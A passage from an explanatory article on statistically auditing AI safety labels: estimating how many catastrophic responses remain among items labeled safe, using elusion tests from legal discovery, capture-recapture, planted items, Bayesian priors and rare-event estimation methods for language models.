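Lawyers face the same problem when they search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit. They call the documents that a search leaves behind the null set. The elusion rate is the share of the null set that is relevant, and it corresponds to the error rate among safe labels. To estimate this rate, lawyers run an elusion test, in which they read a random sample of the null set.

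In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a drug-pricing dispute, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether the drug company should run such a test. The company objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it. The court judged a sample with 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error to be reasonable and proportionate.

For a margin of 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, the usual formula gives a sample of about 2,400 if half the documents are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) remarks on the field's "odd fixation" with the number 2,399. That margin is far too wide for rare documents, because in a null set of 660,000 it amounts to more than 13,000 documents.

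In a patent case, the online retailer Deal Genius ran such a test by reading 2,397 documents from its null set, and found two that were relevant. Favro (2023), the court's special master, put the elusion rate at 0.08% in his order, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, and estimated that about 530 relevant documents remained among 662,502. Without rounding the rate, the estimate is 553, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 2,000.

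Deal Genius then ran one more search that its opponent had proposed. The search returned 28 documents, all relevant and none in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the elusion test and ordered the company to review the results of another search. But the null set held about 590,000 documents when the company drew its sample, so a properly drawn random sample had an 89% chance of missing all 28. The test had probably worked as it should, though the order was still sensible.

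The elusion rate, like the error rate among safe labels, doesn't determine the miss rate. A search that left 553 relevant documents behind would have missed 10% of all relevant documents if it had found 5,000, but 91% if it had found only 54. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) concludes that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of the share of relevant documents found. Such samples may expose a major failure but can't guarantee that the search succeeded. In the invented dataset, even if 2,400 checks found no catastrophes, about 122 could remain hidden.

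### When most reports are false alarms

Auditors may also report catastrophes that aren't there. Suppose 1 in 10,000 safe labels hides a catastrophe, which makes about 10 in the whole pile. The auditors recognize every one, but they also wrongly report one harmless response in 1,000. The share of their reports that are real is

0.0001/(0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 9%

If auditors read the whole pile, they would make about 98 false reports and 10 real ones. In a sample of 3,000, they would make about three false reports and have a 26% chance of encountering a real catastrophe. Treating those three reports as correct would lead them to estimate about 98 hidden catastrophes in the pile, about ten times the true number.

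Dobi and colleagues give a similar warning about measuring rare policy violations at Pinterest. When 0.1% of what users see breaks a policy, a false-positive rate of 0.1% means that about half of the recorded violations are false. They therefore write their labeling model's instructions so that it produces as few false positives as possible while still catching enough of the real violations.

The Rogan-Gladen correction can remove this bias in principle, but only if the auditors' false-positive rate is known very precisely. Suppose a developer uses the certification test from Feng and colleagues to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 responses labeled safe are catastrophic. The judge model catches 90% of catastrophic responses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would flag 0.109% of the dataset if 1 in 10,000 responses were catastrophic and 0.100% if none were. To measure the judge's false-positive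 rate precisely enough to tell these apart, the developer would need more than 330,000 responses that people had confirmed were not catastrophic, over three times as many as the dataset contains.

Repeated adjudication works better, because it concentrates expert time on the few responses that someone has reported. Suppose each new reviewer upholds 95% of real reports and 10% of false ones, and drops the rest. Starting from a full reading of the safe pile, the numbers are:

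| Stage | Real catastrophes left | False reports left | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | 10 | 98 | 9% |
| After a second reviewer | 9 | 10 | 49% |
| After a third reviewer | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The two extra rounds take about 127 readings, far fewer than 97,600, but each reading may need a specialist who can tell whether technical instructions would work. The reviewers also reject about one in ten of the real catastrophes, so sending a disputed report to another expert is safer than dropping it after the first rejection.

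The numbers in the table depend on reviewers making independent mistakes. When a day's violation rate at Pinterest looks suspiciously high, policy experts review the reports that affect it most and typically find that the false ones are borderline. A borderline case may mislead the next reviewer too. If reviewers upheld half of the false reports instead of a tenth, only about 27% of the reports left after both rounds would be real.

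### Checking the riskiest responses first

A classifier can help auditors find catastrophes, but concentrating on its highest scores can raise the upper bound on how many remain hidden. Suppose auditors read the 2,000 items labeled safe that have the highest risk scores, plus a random 1,000 of the other 95,600, and find nothing catastrophic. They now know that the high-scoring group contains no catastrophes, but for the rest, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.3%, or 286 hidden catastrophes. If they had instead drawn all 3,000 at random from the items labeled safe and found nothing, the limit would have been 97.

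Inverse-probability weighting keeps the estimate unbiased if every response has some chance of being selected. Pinterest typically assigns the day's median score to new posts that have no risk score, so that they can still be selected. But in this example, one catastrophe in the low-scoring sample would count as about 96 catastrophes.

The auditors can get a much lower limit if they assume that the classifier is good at recognizing catastrophes. If it ranks 90% of hidden catastrophes in the top 2,000, the chance that two would both fall outside that group is 0.1², or 1%. Reading the top 2,000 and finding no catastrophes would then rule out more than one hidden case, instead of more than 286.

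This assumption is hard to test. Even if all 20 known catastrophes scored in the top group, the 95% lower confidence limit on the classifier's catch rate would be 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. That figure would apply to catastrophes the labelers recognized, but a classifier trained on their labels may have learned to miss the hidden ones they overlooked.

### Comparing two independent searches

Capture-recapture, the ecologists' method behind the earlier estimate of injuries that both of Redwood's labelers missed, can also estimate how many catastrophes nobody has found. Suppose a second team searches the whole dataset without seeing the labels and finds 18 catastrophes, 15 of which were among the 20 already labeled. The team found 15 of the 20 labeled cases, or 75%. If it found 75% of all catastrophes, the total is

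20 × 18/15 = 24

Together, the two searches found 23 of an estimated 24 catastrophes. The labelers caught 15 of the team's 18 cases, which suggests that they caught about 83% of all catastrophes, far more than the 17% that the rule of three could guarantee. This estimate is still imprecise, because the exact 95% interval for 15 out of 18 runs from 59% to 96%. At the lower end, there would be about 34 catastrophes in total.

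The searches have to be independent. If the dataset also contained 30 catastrophic responses in a language that neither team reads, the counts and the estimate of 24 would stay the same, but the true total would be 54. The estimate can also be too high if the teams specialize in different kinds of harm. Experts have to confirm every find, because a false alarm from one team would be counted as a catastrophic response that the other team missed.

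*Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies the same idea to document review. It uses the statistician Anne Chao's estimator to work out how many relevant documents reviewers have not yet found, so that they can stop when they have found enough. Under a more cautious version of the rule, they continue until both the estimate and its 95% confidence interval meet the target. Both versions worked well in simulations. But a search usually has far more relevant documents than a dataset has catastrophes, and when counts are small, a single case can change the estimate substantially. If the second team's 18 finds had included 14 of the labeled cases instead of 15, the estimated number still hidden would have risen from one to about two.

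### Planting catastrophic items

Auditors can also write catastrophic responses and mix them into the labelers' work. If the labelers catch all 59 planted items, the gold-item formula gives 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of such items. If they also missed fewer than 5% of real catastrophes, the 20 labeled cases would imply at most about one missed case.

An error rate estimated from planted items applies to real catastrophes only if they are as easy to recognize as the invented ones. Planted items test labelers only on cases the auditors thought of, and they don't show how many real catastrophes are in the dataset or whether some are of a kind the auditors didn't anticipate.

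The estimate also depends on who writes the items. Ziegler and colleagues found that contractors trying to fool their injury classifiers tended to write borderline or ambiguous examples, while some of the researchers used different tactics and managed to write more blatant ones. Even with the rewriting software, contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to fool the most robust classifier. At that pace, 59 items would take about 26 hours.

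Planting many items creates a further problem, because people recognize targets more often when targets are common. If auditors add 59 catastrophic items to a batch of 3,000, about 2% of the batch is catastrophic, compared with perhaps 0.01% of ordinary work. For some harms, a realistic item would itself be dangerous, so its writer may have to leave out or falsify essential steps. Labelers who judge such an item correctly might still miss a real one.

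Planted items are more useful for correcting a random audit. If the auditors catch 57 of 60 planted items, the exact interval for their catch rate runs from 86% to 99%. At a catch rate of 86%, the upper limit on hidden catastrophes after 3,000 clean checks rises from 97 to about 113. This correction also assumes that the planted items are as hard to recognize as the real ones.

### Using prior knowledge

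In a Bayesian estimate, auditors start with a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible they considered each rate before the audit, and update it with their results. A common prior is the beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which works like having already seen *a* catastrophes in *a* + *b* checks. After *n* clean checks, it becomes Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*).

The table applies five priors to the same 3,000 clean checks. The first two are standard choices meant to express little or no prior knowledge.

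| Prior | Average estimate of hidden catastrophes | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 33 | 97 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 16 | 62 |
| Like having seen 1 in 1,000 | 24 | 73 |
| Like having seen 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 22 |
| Like having seen 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 3 |

Changing only the prior lowers the upper limit from 97 to 3. In the last row, the prior carries as much weight as 100,000 checks, far more than the 3,000 actually made. Even the two "uninformative" priors give limits that differ by a third.

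*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much a prior can change the estimate, using the example of a new contrast agent for medical imaging. An older agent had caused serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the new agent's reaction rate. A prior based on the old agent's record, given only as much weight as data from 28 patients, lowers that limit to 0.11%.

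They argue for using all available knowledge, partly because a limit that looks cautious can distort later calculations. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in a screening program after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affected about 1 baby in 250,000. If the test's false-positive rate was at the upper limit given by the rule of three, the chance that she had the disorder was about 2%. With a prior based on expert advice, the chance was about 5%. If the false-positive rate was assumed to be zero, it was 100%.

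Similarly, an auditor who uses the highest plausible false-alarm rate to judge a first report of a catastrophe would underestimate its credibility and could dismiss it.

Their argument is strongest when there is a good record of a similar case, as there was for the old contrast agent. A developer might have thoroughly audited an earlier dataset, but its error rate could be a poor guide if the prompts, labelers or models have changed. Lin and colleagues also offer a Bayesian version of ATLAS for cases where a guarantee without modeling assumptions would require too many checks. With so few catastrophes, it makes sense to publish the results under several priors, including a skeptic's.

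### Estimating rare failures of language models

Recent research addresses the related problem of estimating the chance that a language model produces a rare harmful response. Even a very small chance matters at scale. ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a failure that occurs once per million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from small tests to much larger deployments. For each prompt, they estimate the probability that the model produces a given harmful output. They then fit a curve to the ten highest probabilities and use it to predict the highest probability in a larger set of prompts. Under their model, the negative natural logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. For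 example, if it falls from 8 to 4 between 100 and 1,000 prompts, it should fall to 2 at 10,000. The corresponding probabilities are 0.03%, 1.8% and 13.5%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These tests needed no human harm labels because software checked for a specific sentence or keyword. Jones and colleagues point out that checking for one sentence misses equally harmful instructions that are worded differently. A keyword could also appear in a harmless warning. The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers have a strong incentive to use different ones.

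*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that concentrates sampling on responses that look likely to turn harmful. Suppose a model starts 1,000 responses, each with a weight of 0.1%. Partway through, the method replaces a worrying response with 100 copies, each with a weight of 0.001%. To keep the total at 1,000, it drops some of the ordinary responses and transfers their weight to similar ones. If two of the copies end in harm and no other response does, the estimated probability is 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000. With 1,000 ordinary samples, the smallest estimate above zero would be 1 in 1,000.

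The estimate is unbiased even if the method picks the wrong responses to copy. But a response counts as harmful when another model's score for it exceeds a threshold, so scoring errors can still make the estimate wrong. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the scoring model wrongly flags one in 100,000 harmless responses, the estimate will be about 11 times too high. If the developers later correct the definition of harm, they can compute a new estimate from the same responses.

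*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies whether a model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is a particular token. Software can verify this exactly, so no harm labels are needed. The probabilities of these events range from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of the remaining cases pass each of seven successive thresholds, the final probability is 0.1⁷, or one in ten million.

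The newer method, tested on small models with up to four layers, usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were equally bad. An older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were much worse, as they are for catastrophic harm.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) provides a more general framework that draws on methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. None of this work estimates how many catastrophic responses are wrongly labeled safe in a fixed dataset. It helps when developers can easily generate new responses and reliably recognize the bad ones. If they had software that reliably recognized catastrophic responses, they could run it on all 97,600 responses labeled safe.

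### What auditors can report

After 3,000 clean checks, the auditors could truthfully write:

"We read 3,000 randomly chosen responses that had been labeled safe and found none that were catastrophic. If we would have recognized every catastrophic response we read, then at 95% confidence, at most 97 of the 97,600 responses labeled safe are catastrophic. The labelers may therefore have caught as few as 17% of the catastrophic responses. Our sample contained no responses in Swahili and only 15 about pathogens."

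The limit of 97 applies only to the pile as a whole. Drug researchers also apply the rule of three to subgroups, such as older patients, and auditors can do the same for kinds of harm. Suppose 500 of the responses labeled safe are about pathogens. A random sample of 3,000 would contain about 15 of them. Finding no catastrophic responses among those 15 rules out only rates above 18%, so up to about 90 of the 500 could still be catastrophic. The sample provides no separate limit for the Swahili responses.

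Reading all 500 responses about pathogens would add only 485 checks and would show how many of the 500 are catastrophic, as long as the readers recognize the ones that are. The count would miss pathogen instructions that the topic search failed to find, for example because the user had disguised the subject, so the auditors should also publish how they searched.
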